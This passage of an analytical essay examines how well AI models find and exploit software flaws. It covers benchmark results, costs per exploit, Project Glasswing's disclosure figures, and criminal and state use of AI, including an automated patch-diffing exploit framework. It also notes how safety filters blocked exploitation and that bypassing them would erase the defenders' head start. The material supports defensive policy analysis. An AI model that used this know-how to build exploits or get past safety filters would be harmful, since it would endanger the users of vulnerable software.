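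Each task starts one step later than Anthropic's Firefox test. The model gets the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that already triggers it, and has two hours to produce a working exploit. Wang and colleagues withheld the fix and switched off standard defences such as loading programs at unpredictable addresses in memory. Under these conditions, Mythos Preview exploited 157 flaws (17%) and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 exploited 120 (13%). GPT-5.4 exploited 54, and no other model exploited more than 15.

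These rates are lower than Anthropic's, but the tests differ too much for a direct comparison. Each model had only one attempt, and the time limit cut Mythos Preview off on about a quarter of the tasks. When Wang and colleagues extended the limit to six hours, Mythos Preview kept producing exploits, whereas Opus 4.6 had stopped making progress after about 30 minutes. Some of the flaws may be impossible to exploit. Across all runs, the models together exploited 239 flaws.

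When Wang and colleagues switched the defences back on and reran the successful tasks, Mythos Preview's successes fell from 157 to 45 and GPT-5.5's from 120 to 21. With OpenAI's safety filters on, GPT-5.5 produced no exploits under the standard instructions, and in 88% of cases the filters stopped it before it had run a command.

The models often broke in through a different flaw from the one they had been given. Mythos Preview did this 69 times and GPT-5.5 did it 90 times, which Wang and colleagues did not count as successes. Sometimes a model noticed a more useful flaw near the first one. More rarely, it decided that the first could not be exploited and searched for another. Some of these may have been old flaws the model remembered from training, but these cases suggest that a model good at exploiting known flaws is likely to be good at finding others too.

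*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) is a smaller benchmark that is closer to a real n-day attack on a well-protected program. It gave nine models 41 V8 flaws, along with the fixes, and kept V8's defences switched on. Mythos Preview, which Lee and Brumley used under an agreement with Anthropic, ran its own code through 18 of the 41 flaws. None of the eight publicly available models did so in the main test, though GPT-5.5 did it once, at a cost of $17.80, when it ran inside OpenAI's own coding tool. In one case, Mythos Preview completed an approach that Lee and another expert had discussed and rejected as too complex to carry out reliably.

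Lee and Brumley warn against reading these scores as success rates for real attacks. They did not test whether an exploit would still work on a slightly different version of the program, or whether an attacker could turn it into something useful. Their test also ran V8 outside the full browser, just as Anthropic's test ran SpiderMonkey.

Public models look less far behind on measures that give credit for partial progress. Mosk reports scores on ExploitBench from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models independently of their developers. The scores, which measure the share of attack goals a model achieved, were 57.2 for Mythos Preview, 40.7 for GPT-5.5 and 38.1 for Opus 4.8.

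The best evidence for newer models comes from *CyberBinGym* (Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), a university project with no co-authors from AI companies. It covers 100 flaws in 53 open-source projects. For each flaw, the models get two compiled programs, one with the flaw and one without, but no source code or advisory. GPT-5.6 triggered the flaw in 88 cases, Anthropic's Opus 5 in 85 and Kimi K3 in 64. GPT-5.6 produced a working exploit for only 20, Opus 5 for 6 and Kimi K3 for none. An attempt by GPT-5.6 took a little over two hours on average and cost $28. When the researchers added standard defences to the 20 programs GPT-5.6 had exploited and rebuilt them, it succeeded on only two.

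The table shows costs for the tests that reported them. Except for the Windows figure, each cost per exploit is the average cost of an attempt multiplied by the number of attempts and divided by the number of successes, so it includes the cost of failed attempts.

| Test | Model | Defences | Flaws exploited | Cost per exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues, Windows kernel | Mythos Preview | On | 8 of 21 | About $2,000 |
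| Lee and Brumley, V8 | Mythos Preview | On | 18 of 41 | About $1,400 |
| Wang and colleagues, mixed software | GPT-5.5 | Off | 120 of 898 | About $260 |
| The same | GPT-5.5 | On | 21 of 898 | About $1,500 |
| Wijayadi and colleagues, compiled programs | GPT-5.6 | Off | 20 of 100 | About $140 |
| The same | GPT-5.6 | On | 2 of 100 | About $1,400 |

The two rows with "The same" leave out the cost of the reruns, and the last rests on only two successes. All four figures with defences on fall between $1,400 and $2,000. They are this close partly by luck, since the software and the models differ, but they suggest that an exploit against defended software costs thousands of dollars rather than hundreds or millions. Google offers $10,000 to the first person to submit a working exploit for each of the V8 flaws that Lee and Brumley used, so the work cost much less with Mythos Preview than Google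 would pay for it.

Spending very little on each attempt does not work yet. GPT-5.6 exploited five of 20 flaws at its highest reasoning setting, which cost $31 per attempt, but none with reasoning turned off, which cost $2.33.

### How much does the fix itself help?

A model that exploits a flaw when given the fix might have found the flaw without it. To measure what disclosure adds, researchers have to run the same model on the same flaws with and without the published information.

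In 2024, Fang and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 15 known flaws, with and without the published advisory. With the advisory, GPT-4 exploited 87% of them, according to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), while GPT-3.5, open-source models and commercial scanners exploited none. Without it, GPT-4's success rate fell to 7%, or one flaw. So at that time, an AI attacker depended almost entirely on someone else finding and describing the flaw. *CVE-Bench* (2025) also tested both conditions, on 40 web application flaws. Lee and Brumley report that the best agents exploited at most 13% of them, so the flaws in the 2024 study may have been unusually easy.

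The gap looks smaller in recent tests. In *AgentCyberRange*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.5 on 110 flaws, some of them planted by the researchers, in 15 real web applications. The model exploited 16.1% of the flaws when it had only the application's address, and 33.0% when it also had hints close to what an attacker learns from a disclosure, such as which pages were vulnerable and to what type of attack.

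Wijayadi and colleagues made the comparison most relevant to n-days, using GPT-5.6 on 20 of the flaws in their study. When the model had only the vulnerable program, it triggered 11 of the flaws and produced two working exploits. When it also had the fixed program, it triggered 18 and produced five, and the average cost fell from $37 to $31. The fixed program showed the model where to look and let it check that a crash came from the flaw the developers had fixed.

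Five exploits against two is a difference of only three flaws, which could easily be chance. In another experiment, Wijayadi and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 three times on each of 20 flaws. A single run exploited 11.7% of them on average, while the three runs together exploited 25%, so repeating the attempt changed the result about as much as supplying the fix had. A review of the successful attempts gives stronger evidence that the fixes helped. In 17 of the 26 successes across all three models, the differences between the two versions led the model straight to the flaw it exploited. In seven more, studying the fix influenced the search less directly. In four of those seven, GPT-5.6 judged the fixed flaw too weak to be useful and looked for a better one.

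Giving the strongest model, GPT-5.6, a written description as well as the fixed program made little difference. It exploited 24% of 50 flaws without a description and 20% with one. GPT-4 had needed the advisory, but GPT-5.6 could apparently work out what it needed from the fix. If so, developers gain less time than before by publishing a fix without an explanation.

Smaller models can also exploit simpler flaws without being given an explanation. *PoCEvolve* (Tran, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) generated proofs of concept for flaws in JavaScript packages from the fix and the surrounding code alone. It succeeded on 58.4% of the flaws using GPT-4o-mini, an old and cheap model, and on up to 85.3% using the newer Qwen3.7-Plus, at an average cost of 3 to 25 cents per flaw. With a detailed report available, the system reached 71.7%. These flaws are much easier to exploit than those in a browser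 engine or a kernel. Some of the proofs of concept only make a program hang, but others run an attacker's commands.

Tran and colleagues also examined 26,803 publicly recorded flaws whose fixes were on the code-hosting site GitHub. For 97.1% of them, the fix became public before the flaw did, by a median of 18 days. An attacker who watches for fixes and can recognise the important ones often has more than two weeks before most users have any reason to suspect a problem.

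The newer comparisons suggest that published information roughly doubles a strong model's chance of exploiting a flaw, whereas GPT-4 could rarely exploit one without it. This is evidence that better models raise p (the chance of an attack without disclosure) as well as q (the chance of an attack because of it) in the break-even condition. But the tests exaggerate how well a model does without a published fix, because every program they gave the model contained a flaw that somebody had already found. A real attacker may spend a lot of money searching programs that have no useful flaws.

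None of these comparisons includes Mythos Preview, which produced by far the most working exploits in the tests that did include it. *CyberGym* (2025) is suitably designed for a larger comparison and covers more than a thousand flaws. At its lowest level, a model gets only the unfixed source code, and the next level adds a description. The two highest levels add details of the crash and then the fix, according to *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026). But CyberGym scores only crashes, and the models differ most in what they can do after the crash. Wang and colleagues' benchmark does score working exploits, and researchers can include or withhold the description, the triggering input and the fix separately. The published results cover only the setting in which the model gets the description and the triggering input but not the fix.

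## Who can run AI discovery at scale?

A real search may find no flaws, unlike the benchmarks, so who can run one depends on what a whole campaign costs and how many of its findings are real.

### Yields and costs

For the Mythos Preview searches, Carlini and colleagues put a program and its source code on an isolated system. The model first rated each file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain an interesting flaw. The team then ran many copies of the model in parallel, each on a different file and told little more than to find a vulnerability. A copy would read the code, guess at a flaw, run the program to check and write a report. A final copy threw out reports of minor problems.

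A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total and found the 27-year-old flaw and several dozen others, an average of a few hundred dollars per finding. The run that found the old flaw cost less than $50, but the team points out that this number only makes sense in hindsight. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg cost about $10,000.

The team says it found thousands more flaws of high or critical severity. Outsiders could not check this at the time because nearly all of the flaws were unpatched, but the team published cryptographic fingerprints of some findings so that it could later prove it already had them. Contractors reviewed 198 reports by hand. They agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases and were within one level of it in 98%. The team extrapolates from this to more than a thousand critical flaws, but it sent its most severe reports to the contractors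 first, so the 198 may not be typical. Agreement about severity also doesn't show what share of the reports are genuine. For memory errors that share is close to 100%, because an automatic tool confirms each one. All 112 bugs that Anthropic found with the earlier Opus 4.6 and reported to Firefox were real.

Firefox also allows a rough comparison between the two models. Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in two weeks, and Mozilla rated 14 of them high severity. Mozilla later reported 271 bugs that Mythos Preview had found for Firefox 150, 180 of them high severity, according to Pesoli and colleagues. That is about twelve times as many, but the model is only part of the reason. By then, Mozilla had built a system on top of its existing testing tools that generated test cases, ran them in parallel, removed duplicates and tracked each bug through to release. The baseline of 22 may also be too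 low, since Anthropic says it sent Mozilla 112 bugs.

The largest campaign came from Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. Unit 42's *The Frontier AI Vulnerability Burst* describes NOVA, a system that examined 3,915 open-source projects in two months and confirmed 14,090 vulnerabilities. Some of its AI agents looked for flaws, others wrote a proof of concept and replayed it in a clean environment, and others tried to reject the finding. People took part only in the final review. For comparison, OSS-Fuzz, a programme that fuzzes open-source software, took about seven years to help find and fix 10,000 vulnerabilities in 1,000 projects.

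The total of 14,090 may overstate the number of separate defects. NOVA recorded 1,280 flaws in packages that other software depends on, and 4,141 cases in which an application could reach such a flaw through its own code. If the total includes those 4,141 cases, the number of separate defects is closer to 10,000. The share of findings rated high or critical is 40% under version 4.0 of the standard scoring system and 29% under version 3.1. Palo Alto Networks also sells the kind of protection that the post recommends.

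Only 8% of NOVA's findings were the kinds of flaw that fuzzing is good at finding, such as memory errors. Many of the rest were logic errors, such as failing to properly check what a user is allowed to do. Google's analysts found that flaws AI probably discovered tend to be more serious than others. Half of them let an attacker run code remotely, compared with 26% of other flaws, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). The analysts think this difference largely reflects where researchers point their AI tools.

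None of the dollar figures include the work of checking. Pesoli and colleagues define the cost of a validated finding as

(C_G + C_V) / (N × π)

where C_G is the cost of generating the reports, C_V the cost of checking them, N the number of reports and π the share that turn out to be genuine. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a campaign produces 100 reports at $500 each, and a specialist who charges $100 an hour spends two hours on each. If 90 are genuine, each one costs about $780. If only 20 are, each costs $3,500.

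### One flaw in curl

Curl's security team judged only one of the five "confirmed" vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview reported in the program to be real, a share of 20%. Curl transfers data and runs in more than 20 billion installations, and its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, described the results in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026). The model's report covered 178,000 lines of code. After some hours of review, the team concluded that three of the five findings were false alarms about behaviour the documentation already describes, one was an ordinary bug, and one was a vulnerability of low severity. The report also described about twenty ordinary bugs, with hardly any false alarms. Stenberg concluded that the hype around the model had been primarily marketing.

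The model may have come to curl late, since other AI tools, including OpenAI's Codex Security, had already prompted 200 to 300 fixes over the previous eight to ten months. These probably included fixes for a dozen or more published vulnerabilities. Stenberg says the first tools had more and easier bugs to find, and that new ones are slowly becoming harder to find. We should expect this if curl's flaws are running out, as Ozment and Schechter thought OpenBSD's were, though Stenberg was still receiving new reports as he wrote.

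The curl scan found no memory errors, so the five claims depended on the model's judgement of what counts as a vulnerability. This may be why they fared so much worse than the Firefox reports.

Stenberg and Anthropic agree about more than his title suggests. He thinks AI tools are far better at finding security flaws than any earlier code analyser, that any project that hasn't used one will probably find a huge number of problems, and that refusing to use one gives attackers time to find them first. But he doubts that anyone needs Mythos Preview for this.

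### Many models can find flaws, but few can exploit them

He is mostly right about finding flaws. Carlini and colleagues ran several models once on each of about 7,000 entry points in roughly 1,000 open-source projects and graded the worst crash each model could cause on a scale from 1 to 5. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes in the lowest two grades. Opus 4.6, which anyone could buy, caused roughly 250 to 275, a little under half as many.

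The gap in exploitation was far wider. Mythos Preview earned the highest grade on ten programs by taking full control of them, while Opus 4.6 caused a single crash at grade 3. In a separate test on flaws in Firefox 147, Mythos Preview wrote working exploits 181 times, and Opus 4.6 did so twice in several hundred attempts.

Unit 42 also found a modest gap between models in discovery. In a comparison on 14 projects, the most productive model found 235 confirmed flaws and the least productive found 139. Nearly every model Unit 42 tried could find real flaws, including open-weight models, which people can download and run on their own machines.

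By holding back Mythos Preview, Anthropic denied attackers a model that is much better at writing exploits but only somewhat better at finding flaws. That protects browsers and operating systems, where exploits are hard to write. It protects much less against logic errors, which made up much of what NOVA found and often take little skill to exploit. Even GPT-4o-mini was enough to exploit many of the JavaScript packages that Tran and colleagues tested.

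The models in Unit 42's comparison found similar numbers of flaws, but mostly different ones. The top model found 235, including 185 that no other model found, and even the least productive found 93 that the others missed. This weakens the case for disclosure in Rescorla's formula, which depends on attackers being likely to find the same flaw. A developer who fixes everything one model reports may remove few of the flaws that an attacker using another model would find in the same code.

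Unit 42 also searched public records for all 14,090 of NOVA's findings. It found 85, most of which other people had published two to eight weeks after NOVA found them. Unit 42 takes this as a sign that many organisations are scanning the same software. But 85 is 0.6% of the findings, close to the rate of under 1% in ninety days from RAND's collection, which predates these tools. The true overlap must be higher, because anyone who reported a flaw privately in those weeks would probably still be waiting for a fix, and attackers don't publish what they find.

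### What developers have that attackers lack

If models that anyone can download find real flaws, developers need other advantages to stay ahead. Makers of closed-source software can give a model the source code, which outsiders usually can't. This helps, though in one test GPT-5.6 triggered about half of the flaws using only the compiled program. Developers of open-source software don't have this advantage. Anthropic and Unit 42 were outsiders to the projects they searched and worked from public code, and a criminal group could do the same.

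Testing systems are a more solid advantage. Unit 42 found that a single model asked to find vulnerabilities produces too much noise and still misses whole parts of the code, so it built NOVA around the models. Mozilla could build on testing tools it had developed over years. An attacker has to build a testing system from scratch, though probably only once, since a system like NOVA works on thousands of programs.

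Large developers also have more money, but that doesn't keep criminals out, because a successful extortion gang can afford the $20,000 that the OpenBSD search cost. Some criminals steal the computing instead. Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, dealt with several intrusions in 2026 in which attackers used a victim's cloud account to run language models, according to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026). The charges sometimes passed $100,000 in a day, enough to pay for five such searches. However, a stolen account only gives access to the models its owner can use, and those models still have their safety filters.

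A developer can also use more of what a search finds than an attacker can. A flaw like the one in FFmpeg is worth fixing even if hardly anybody could exploit it, but it is useless to an attacker. Pesoli and colleagues account for this by also dividing the cost by the share of genuine findings that are exploitable. In the made-up campaign with 90 genuine findings, if one in ten is exploitable, each useful flaw costs an attacker about $7,800, not counting the cost of identifying the exploitable flaws and writing the exploits. Most attackers have cheaper ways in. Pesoli and colleagues cite Verizon's 2025 survey of breaches, in which intruders got in by exploiting a vulnerability in 20% of cases and by abusing credentials in 22%.

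Finally, developers can work in the open. They can hire contractors and invite outsiders to test their products under published rules. Anthropic's researchers followed such rules when they examined closed-source software. Developers can also ask an AI company for access to a model it hasn't released.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic set up Project Glasswing to give defenders an advantage through early access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven launch partners, among them Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Cisco, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. They could use Mythos Preview to look for flaws in their own code and in open-source software, examine compiled programs and test their systems by simulating attacks.

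Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits. That would pay for about 5,000 searches the size of the OpenBSD one, at the same price. Once the credits ran out, participants were to pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, five times the price of Opus 4.6. Anthropic also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations, with $2.5 million going to two Linux Foundation projects, Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. Partners were to share what they learned as far as they could, and Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days.

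In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries would join the project. Many supplied power, water, healthcare or communications, and all had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic brings its most powerful Mythos AI model to India* reported that the new countries included India, France, Japan and South Korea. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. By then, the first partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and Anthropic said it would gradually shift its help from finding flaws towards getting them fixed.

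Some open-source developers got access more slowly. Stenberg accepted an offer through Alpha-Omega and signed the contract, then waited for weeks. In the end, someone else with access ran the scan and sent him the results.

Two hundred organisations is also far fewer than the hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers that Anthropic thinks will probably need the strongest cyber tools. In October 2026 Anthropic moved the Glasswing members into a larger Cyber Verification Program, in which security professionals apply for one of three levels of access. All three include the newer Mythos 5.1, with fewer of the filters that normally block cyber requests.

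Other defensive tools don't require membership of a programme like Glasswing. Stenberg's project used OpenAI's Codex Security. Anthropic has released a similar product, Claude Security, which scans code with the company's public models. Google uses an agent called Big Sleep to find flaws and a tool called CodeMender to repair them. Microsoft joined Glasswing as a launch partner.

### What is a head start worth?

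In June 2026, Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, and warned that those companies could release them without safeguards. That timeline would give Glasswing's first partners a head start of about 8 to 14 months, counting from April.

By one measure, Mythos Preview's lead over its nearest competitor was already much smaller. In the ExploitGym tests, GPT-5.5, which was on public sale, exploited about three-quarters as many flaws as Mythos Preview with its safety filters off, but none with them on. OpenAI's filters therefore held back attackers without Mythos Preview more than a shortage of capable models did, and the head start could end early if somebody finds a reliable way round those filters. It could also end when an open-weight model becomes good enough, since anyone who downloads one can remove its safeguards. The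 open-weight model Kimi K3 triggered most of the flaws in CyberBinGym but exploited none.

The earlier race model gives a rough idea of how much the head start helps defenders. With illustrative rates, developers with early access find each flaw at a rate of 1 a year, while attackers find it at the old rate of 0.1 until they get similar tools and at 1 afterward. The table shows the chance that defenders find a given flaw first.

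| Head start | Developer searches with AI (d = 1) | Developer does not (d = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 9% |
| 6 months | 67% | 13% |
| 12 months | 77% | 17% |

A head start helps a good deal if the developer uses it to search, and very little otherwise. The search rate matters more than the length of the head start. A developer who searched at a rate of 10 would find 99% of the flaws first with a head start of only six months. The model treats a flaw as fixed once a defender finds it, which makes defenders look more successful than they would be, because finding flaws is now much faster than fixing them.

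### Software that nobody searches

An attacker still needs only one flaw. Suppose a program has 100 exploitable flaws, the developer finds and fixes 95, and attackers have a 20% chance of finding each of the remaining five. The chance that they find at least one is still 67%. If the developer misses only one flaw, the chance falls to 20%. Most of the benefit of searching therefore comes when few flaws are left, and a developer who stops after fixing 50 has made attackers' work only slightly harder.

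This overstates the attackers' position for products such as browsers, where an attack usually takes several flaws together. The objection is stronger for software as a whole. A criminal who doesn't care which company he robs can pick whichever product has been searched least, so thorough searches of Firefox and curl may push him towards other products.

Glasswing does little for volunteers who maintain small packages, because Anthropic chose partners whose software matters to very large numbers of people. These volunteers lack the budget, and usually the time, to run AI discovery at scale.

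But somebody else may now search small projects. Most of the projects that Unit 42 scanned had fewer than 10,000 lines of code, and nearly all were packages written in Go, JavaScript or TypeScript. A security company paid for the scans to protect its customers and show what it could do. If this continues, few projects will go unsearched for lack of money, but there will be too few people who can deal with the results.

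Outside searchers have weaker incentives than a developer, though. Unit 42 can choose which projects to scan and when to stop, and it gains little by returning to a package whose maintainer never answers.

### Criminals search too

In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported the first zero-day exploit that its analysts believed criminals had developed with AI. Prominent criminal groups were planning to use it in a mass attack. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication, the extra check after a password, in a popular open-source, web-based system administration tool, but an attacker still needed a valid login. The developer had built a mistaken assumption about what the program could trust into the login logic, so a fuzzer looking for crashes would probably have missed the flaw.

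Google inferred the use of AI from the exploit's code. The script had many explanatory comments, detailed help menus and an invented severity score, all in a textbook style typical of language models. Google was highly confident that a model had helped to find the flaw and write the exploit, but didn't believe the model was its own Gemini.

The evidence that a model wrote the script is much stronger than the evidence that a model found the flaw. The first comes from the script's style. For the second, Google relies mainly on the type of flaw, since language models are good at noticing when a program's exceptions contradict its rules, though a person could have noticed it too.

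It is also not clear why the attack failed. Google Threat Intelligence Group said its discovery of the plan may have prevented the exploit's use, and it worked with the tool's developer to disclose the flaw. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) reports that mistakes in the criminals' implementation had probably interfered as well. The case is evidence that criminals are trying to carry out attacks with zero-day exploits built using AI, but not that they have succeeded.

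John Hultquist, the group's chief analyst, thinks there are probably many more AI-built zero-days than anyone has traced, according to Axios' *AI-assisted hacking is already here, Google warns*. Google recognised this one by traces that a more careful criminal would have deleted, so his view is plausible, and nobody can count the others.

State-linked groups are also trying to find flaws with AI. Google's analysts saw a suspected Chinese group, posing as a security auditor, ask Gemini to look for flaws in router software. Other attackers experimented with an add-on for Claude that contains more than 85,000 past vulnerability cases, which help a model spot similar mistakes. North Korea's APT45 sent thousands of repetitive prompts, but they concerned flaws that were already public.

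The most advanced system Google has found attackers using also works on public flaws. In November 2026, Help Net Security reported that Google had found an exposed server running a framework called exploit_agent, which used several language models to attack websites. The framework compares popular web applications before and after a patch, works out what the patch fixed, writes an exploit and runs it. Google described this as the first time it had seen attackers automate "vulnerability discovery and exploitation" without a human involved. But the flaws the framework looked for were n-days, so in the terms of the asymmetry argument this was exploitation rather than discovery.

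According to NTN24's *Google lanza preocupante advertencia sobre la IA en manos de ciberdelincuentes*, Google says a model has far less to read when it starts from a published fix than when it searches for zero-days. An attacker with a fixed budget will therefore usually do better with n-days. This supports the asymmetry argument's claim that defenders gain most from discovery, but they do so only because attackers have an easier option. If developers shortened the patch gap enough to remove that option, attackers would have more reason to search for zero-days, and the models they would need are already available.

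## Can developers fix flaws as fast as AI reports them?

In May 2026, six weeks after launching Project Glasswing, Anthropic said that progress on software security now depended on how fast people could verify, report and patch the flaws AI had found, rather than on how fast they could find flaws. Anthropic's later records support this, although the figures critics quote most often make the shortage of fixes look worse than it is.

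### What the Glasswing figures count

The total of more than 23,000 findings comes from that May update, by which time Mythos Preview had scanned over 1,000 open-source projects and produced 23,019 candidates. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that the model produces, before anybody checks it. The total leaves out what Glasswing's partners found in their own software. They verified at least 129,000 flaws between April and July, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*, though the survey behind that number covered only some partners.

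Either one of six outside security firms reproduces a candidate flaw, judges its severity and writes a report for the maintainer, or Anthropic sends the candidate unchecked to maintainers who have asked for that. Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals on a dashboard, and Coopersmith (2026) copied part of the May version into a mailing-list post, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*.

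| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Of these, sent unchecked | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of reported | 6% | 12% |

By November, maintainers had patched fewer than 2% of the candidates but 12% of the flaws that Anthropic had told them about. The second figure better reflects how maintainers responded, because they can't fix flaws they don't know about.

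VulnCheck, a company that sells data on exploited vulnerabilities, compared the 23,000 findings with 126 published CVEs in its July report, *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026). But Anthropic had reported only about 1,600 of those findings by late May, and many maintainers publish a GitHub advisory instead of a CVE, or fix the flaw without publishing anything. In November the dashboard counted 230 CVEs and 503 GitHub advisories.

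VulnCheck researcher Patrick Garrity also counted 27 patches, as of 21 July, for 1,611 findings subject to a 90-day deadline (Garrity, 2026, *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report*). The findings are listed in Anthropic's disclosure ledger, which publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of each one and adds the details later. Anthropic had not updated the ledger since 22 May, so the count was two months out of date, and the dashboard had already shown 97 patches in May. Garrity's fairer complaint was that more than 150 of the findings had passed the deadline and Anthropic had published nothing new about them.

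The ledger and the dashboard still disagreed in November. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) found 217 fixes in the ledger and called the result a staggering failure, while the dashboard showed 629 on the same data. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) repeated the lower number. The gap may exist partly because the ledger names a finding only when its disclosure window closes, but Garrity suspects that nobody checks the ledger carefully. In June, the security writer Bruce Schneier had complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that Anthropic was asking for trust while withholding details. Outsiders still can't fully check the higher figure.

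Even if it is right, the backlog is growing. Between the two dates in the table, Anthropic's models produced about 91 new candidates a day, Anthropic reported about 21 a day, and maintainers patched about three. At that pace, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the 4,458 flaws they knew about but had not patched, even if no new reports arrived. That estimate is too pessimistic, since some of those reports are wrong or trivial and patches lag behind reports.

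In May, Anthropic offered three explanations for the low number of patches. Most reports were still early in their 90-day window, some maintainers fixed flaws without announcing it, and the reports were adding to an already overloaded system. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down. The first explanation is weaker now. Anthropic also said that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, but that average can include only patched flaws, which at the time were 75 of the 530 serious ones it had reported.

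### What one fix costs

The formula that Pesoli and colleagues use for the cost of a validated finding stops before anyone repairs anything. For a finding that a maintainer accepts, they add two more costs:

(C_G + C_V + C_R + C_T) / (N × π)

As before, C_G and C_V are the costs of generating and checking N reports, and π is the share that prove genuine. C_R is the cost of packaging each genuine finding with tests, a suggested patch and an explanation. C_T is the cost of triage, which here includes the maintainer's work of setting priorities, reviewing the change and releasing it. (A further term covers proving how much harm a flaw could do, where somebody needs that to set priorities.)

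The sender pays to generate and check every report, but packaging and triage apply only to the genuine ones. Dividing through, the cost of one accepted fix is

g/π + v/π + r + t

where g and v are the costs of generating and checking one report, and r and t are the costs of packaging and triaging one genuine flaw. False reports inflate the first two terms. A cheaper model reduces only the first.

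In the earlier hypothetical campaign, each report cost $500 to generate and took a specialist two hours to check, at $100 an hour. Suppose packaging takes another three hours and the maintainer's work takes five, at the same rate.

| Scenario | Generating | Checking | Packaging | Maintainer | Cost per fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 a report, 90% genuine | $556 | $222 | $300 | $500 | $1,578 |
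| $5 a report, 90% genuine | $6 | $222 | $300 | $500 | $1,028 |
| $5 a report, 20% genuine | $25 | $1,000 | $300 | $500 | $1,825 |
| $5 a report, 90% genuine, AI does most checking and packaging | $6 | $22 | $50 | $500 | $578 |

Making generation a hundred times cheaper cuts the cost of a fix by only about a third, and human work accounts for more than 99% of the remaining cost. If the reports are also prepared carelessly, as in the third row, a fix costs more than it did at the start. In the last row, AI does most of the sender's work, and the maintainer's five hours make up almost seven-eighths of the cost.

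The dollar figures also don't account for maintainers' limited time. A volunteer who can spare five hours a week for security will finish about 52 fixes a year, however little the reports cost to produce. Pesoli and colleagues therefore suggest judging AI searches of open-source software by accepted fixes per maintainer-hour.

They apply the model to the Firefox search with Opus 4.6, in which Anthropic submitted 112 reports and Mozilla counted 22 vulnerabilities, so π is about 20%. If checking took between half an hour and two hours per report, at $100 to $250 an hour, it cost between $255 and $2,545 per vulnerability. They guess that generating the reports cost $227 to $909 per vulnerability. They acknowledge that these ranges rest on assumed costs, but the ranges show that checking can easily cost as much as running the model. The other reports described real bugs that did not count as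 vulnerabilities, so the 20% is not an error rate.

### False reports, and too many true ones

That distinction explains much of the disagreement about the quality of AI reports. Anthropic's outside firms confirmed 94% of the 6,376 findings they had reviewed by November. Curl's maintainers confirmed a much smaller share of the reports from OSS Scanner, a free service that Anthropic launched in October for open-source projects that choose to join. It sends reports without human review. Of 34 reports on curl, the maintainers decided 19 were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and had yet to assess nine, according to VulnCheck. They had therefore confirmed 24% of the reports they had judged, close to the one in five from the Mythos Preview scan.

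Anthropic had checked its own sample of 97 serious findings from 48 projects, and judged only one to be false and 85 to meet its standard for disclosure, according to The Geek's *Anthropic запустила бесплатный сканер уязвимостей для открытого кода*. The results can all be correct because the reviewers answer different questions. An outside firm checks whether the bug exists, while a maintainer also considers whether an attacker could reach it and whether the project ever promised to prevent it. Anthropic's 94% includes duplicates and real bugs that the maintainer will probably never fix.

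The model also overrates severity. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) found that Claude rated 91.5% of findings high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3% of the same findings. Mature software may have few serious flaws left to report. According to a May post quoted by Willison (2026), every vulnerability people had found in curl in recent years was of low or medium severity, and the last high-severity one was from October 2023.

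In response, some maintainers have stopped paying for reports. Curl ended its paid bug bounty in January 2026, and Google suspended its open-source reward programme in October. This should discourage people who submit guesses in the hope of a reward, but it will do little to reduce reports from AI companies and security firms, which send them for other reasons. It may also drive away skilled researchers who relied on the money.

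Senders can prevent most false reports by checking them first, and can make minor ones less of a burden by rating their severity honestly, so that maintainers know which can wait. Neither step reduces the work of fixing a large number of real, serious flaws. Linux maintainers have also complained about the load.

Anthropic caused some of the waste itself by reporting many duplicates to maintainers. It defines a duplicate as a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another of its findings. The ledger's duplicates rose from two in September to more than 1,600 in November, and Anthropic's total of reported flaws fell that month when it stopped counting duplicates. VulnCheck took the rise as a sign that other people were finding and fixing the flaws first, but Anthropic's definition doesn't cover those cases.

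### The danger of a queue

By November, the outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, and 1,862 had gone to maintainers by that route. The other 4,000-plus include duplicates and flaws the maintainers already knew about, but Anthropic says many confirmed bugs are waiting because it lacks the capacity to report them. Somebody could steal this collection of unreported bugs, as happened with the National Security Agency's collection, or find the same flaws independently.

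The earlier race model treated a flaw as fixed once defenders found it. Adding a wait of W years before the fix, the chance that defenders find a flaw first and also fix it before attackers find it is

d/(a + d) × e^(−aW)

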